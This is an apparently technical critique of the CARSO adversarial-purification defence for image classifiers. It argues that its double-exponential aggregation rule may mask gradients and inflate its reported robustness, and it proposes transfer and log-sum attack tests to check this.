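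Suppose there are two classes and three draws, and the first two draws each give logits of (2, 0). The table shows how two possible third draws affect the decision.

| Third draw | S for class 1 | S for class 2 | CARSO's rule | Logit averaging | Probability averaging | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 0) | 14.78 | 3.00 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| (−4, 5) | 14.80 | 150.41 | Class 2 | Class 2 | Class 1 | Class 1 |

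In the first row, an attacker has greatly lowered the logit of class 1 on the third draw. This changes the result of logit averaging but has almost no effect on CARSO's rule, because exp(−10) is close to zero and the other two draws still contribute 7.39 each. In the second row, the attacker has also raised the logit of class 2 to 5. This adds 148 to the sum for class 2, so the third draw outweighs the other two.

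Ballarin and colleagues designed the rule so that an attacker couldn't change the decision by controlling only a few reconstructions. They correctly show that lowering one logit has little effect. They argue that the rule also defends well against raised logits because the normalizing term Z grows too. But Z is the same for every class, so it changes only the reported probabilities, not the decision. With eight draws, one reconstruction's logit for a wrong class can outweigh the other seven's logits for the right class if it exceeds each of them by slightly more than ln 7, or about 2.

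The rule is closely related to probability averaging. Since softmax divides exp(z_c) by the draw's total T = Σ exp(z_j), the sum for class c is also

S_c = Σ Tᵢ p_c(rᵢ).

CARSO therefore picks the same class as a weighted average of the probabilities, in which draws with larger totals count for more. If the totals are equal, it picks the same class as an unweighted average.

These weights have little to do with how reliable a draw is. The logits (0, 2) and (3, 5) give the same probabilities, but they can lead to different results if the first two draws are again (2, 0). With a third draw of (0, 2), the sums are 15.8 and 9.4, so class 1 wins. With a third draw of (3, 5), they are 34.9 and 150.4, so class 2 wins. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the probabilities, so training with it doesn't directly control whether a draw's logits are all high or all low.

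### Nearly equal decisions, very different robustness

Ballarin and colleagues also tested CARSO with the three standard rules, using the same eight draws per picture and the same attack.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double exponential | 86.86% | 76.13% | 68.06% | 66.65% |
| Logit averaging | 86.88% | 0.86% | 68.08% | 4.36% |
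| Probability averaging | 86.88% | 0.92% | 68.07% | 4.39% |
| Majority vote | 86.91% | 86.02% (unreliable) | 68.05% | 66.98% (unreliable) |

On clean pictures, the four rules differ by at most 0.05 points. They would probably differ more if the eight draws often led to different labels, since each rule handles disagreement differently. All eight draws therefore seem to share most of the errors on clean pictures, so combining the draws can correct very few of them. One possible reason is that the trained decoder's output depends little on its random input, which would make the eight reconstructions nearly identical. The paper has no results for a single draw, which would show directly how much the other seven add.

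CARSO's robustness to attack appears to depend heavily on the aggregation rule. With either averaging rule, CARSO is far less robust than its classifier alone, which scores 67.73% on CIFAR-10. A purifier can make a system easier to attack, as Gu and Rigazio found in 2015, because a small change to the input may make the decoder produce a very different image.

Ballarin and colleagues take the contrast between the aggregation rules as strong support for theirs. But preventing one draw from dominating the result can't explain the contrast, because averaging probabilities also limits each draw's influence. The attack must have changed many draws at once to bring accuracy below 1%.

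If a perturbation makes the same wrong class score higher than the right one on all eight draws, no rule in the table can recover the right answer. In CARSO's sum, every term for the wrong class is then larger than the matching term for the right one. CARSO's rule could do better only on attacked pictures where the right class still scores higher on some draws, and those draws have large enough totals to outweigh the rest. To explain the reported difference, this would have to happen on about three quarters of all CIFAR-10 test pictures, which seems unlikely because the two rules agree so closely on clean pictures.

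An attack on the majority vote has almost no gradient to follow, because a small change to a picture usually leaves the vote counts unchanged. More than 99% of the gradient samples were either zero or not valid numbers, and Ballarin and colleagues rightly dismiss the resulting scores as gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, however, the majority vote scored only 0.33 points higher than their own double-exponential rule, so the attack on their rule was barely more successful than one with almost no usable gradient.

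### How the rule could mask the gradient

A double exponential can turn a modest lead into near-total certainty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, explain why this matters. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_c∇z_c, summed over the wrong classes,

where y is the right class. If p_y is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, every term is close to zero. Computers round extremely small numbers to zero, and the attack then has no direction to follow.

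The next table applies this to eight identical draws with two classes, where the wrong class always has a logit of 0.

| Logit of the right class | Probability of the wrong class, one draw | Probability of the wrong class, CARSO's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 12% | about 10⁻²² |
| 3 | 5% | about 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| 5 | 0.7% | about 10⁻⁵¹² |

The usual 32-bit format can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. Once the logit reaches 3, the computer therefore stores the wrong class's probability as zero, even though the classifier's own probability for that class is still 5%.

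Croce and Hein found a defence with 89.48% accuracy against an attack using cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against one using the difference of logits ratio, a loss they designed for such cases. It divides the gap between the scores of the right class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss.

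AutoAttack also used this loss against CARSO, which should have helped if cross-entropy failed. But CARSO exponentiates the logits, and the ratio in the loss corrects only for constant scaling. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and its rival a logit of 1, a small change in the correct class's logit affects the gap between their sums about 55 times as much as an equal change in the rival's. The gradient then mostly shows how to lower the correct class and gives little information about how to raise a wrong one. Draws with high logits also dominate the gradient, so the attack may do little to change the others.

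Some evidence suggests that saturation was not complete. Ballarin and colleagues report that AutoAttack's built-in checks found no problem with their rule, although the same checks flagged the majority vote, so most of the gradients were probably not exactly zero. They could still have pointed in poor directions, as happened with CrossMax.

An exact gradient through the decoder doesn't rule out gradient masking either. Boytsov and colleagues found masking in a denoiser with well-defined gradients throughout. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests image-compression models as purifiers. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients through the defence, but its robust accuracy collapsed when the attacker used an approximate gradient instead.

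### The developers' checks

Ballarin and colleagues ran two more checks for gradient masking. In the first, they let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell below 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below 1% on CIFAR-100 and to about zero on TinyImageNet-200, all no better than guessing.

This is a weak test because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, an attacker with a limit of 0.5 can already turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The first step of each attack in AutoAttack is also twice the limit. At a limit of 0.95, that step can push almost every pixel it changes to black or white, which destroys the picture even if the gradient points in a useless direction.

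The test can still expose severe gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that one ResNet-20 failed it, keeping 16% accuracy under an attack that could change every pixel value by the full range, because the attack's cross-entropy gradients were uninformative. CARSO passed the test, so its gradients are at least more informative than that network's.

Plotting accuracy against the size of the limit would be more informative, because it would show whether accuracy falls steadily or stays suspiciously high at moderate limits. Lin and colleagues ran this kind of check on their diffusion purifiers, using ten web pages and limits from 8 to 128 brightness steps. DC-4's accuracy fell to 30% at the highest limit.

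For the second check, Ballarin and colleagues used the attack that Lee and Kim developed for diffusion purifiers. CARSO scored 76.89% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 76.13% under AutoAttack. This agreement adds little evidence of robustness, because this attack also uses cross-entropy and computes its gradients through the same aggregation rule, so any gradient masking by that rule would affect both attacks.

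Neither check included an attack that works without gradients. Croce and Hein used one, the Square Attack, in their own tests of random defences. It changes random parts of the picture and keeps the changes that help on average over 20 runs. It was much weaker than the gradient attacks in those tests, leaving one defence with 78.61% accuracy when a gradient attack reduced it to 48.81%. Surviving the Square Attack would therefore be weak evidence that CARSO is robust.

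### A test that would decide the matter

The most direct test is to attack a version of CARSO that averages probabilities, then classify the same attacked pictures with the double-exponential rule. The attack already lowers the averaging version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.92%. A tester would check that the attack's changes to the pictures stay within the size limit, then run the unchanged defence on those pictures with new random numbers.

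If accuracy fell far below 76%, the reported robustness would be too high and the rule would have been masking the gradient. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, tested CrossMax this way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends transfer tests, preferably from a model as similar as possible to the defended one. Here the two versions of the defence share a classifier and a purifier, and they make nearly the same decisions on clean pictures.

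A high score would be less conclusive. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a defence can survive transferred perturbations simply because its weaknesses differ from those of the model that the attacker used. In that case, an attacker could target CARSO's own rule in a form that doesn't saturate, by replacing each sum with its logarithm:

log S_c = log Σ exp(z_c(rᵢ)).

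The logarithm always increases with S, so the same class still scores highest, but the scores return to the size of ordinary logits. For eight draws with logits of 5 and 0, the gap between the sums is about 1,179, while the gap between their logarithms is 5. Cross-entropy then has a usable gradient, and the attack still targets exactly the decision that CARSO makes.

The tester could also fix the random numbers, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends as a check on attacks against random defences. CARSO would then give the same answer every time for a given image, and the standard version of AutoAttack, including the Square Attack, would apply. If the attack still failed, the randomness couldn't be the reason.

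No independent team appears to have published a re-evaluation of CARSO. Ballarin and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so others could run these tests without training new models. Until someone does, it will remain unclear whether CARSO's 76% reflects real robustness, though the results with the other rules make gradient masking the more likely explanation.
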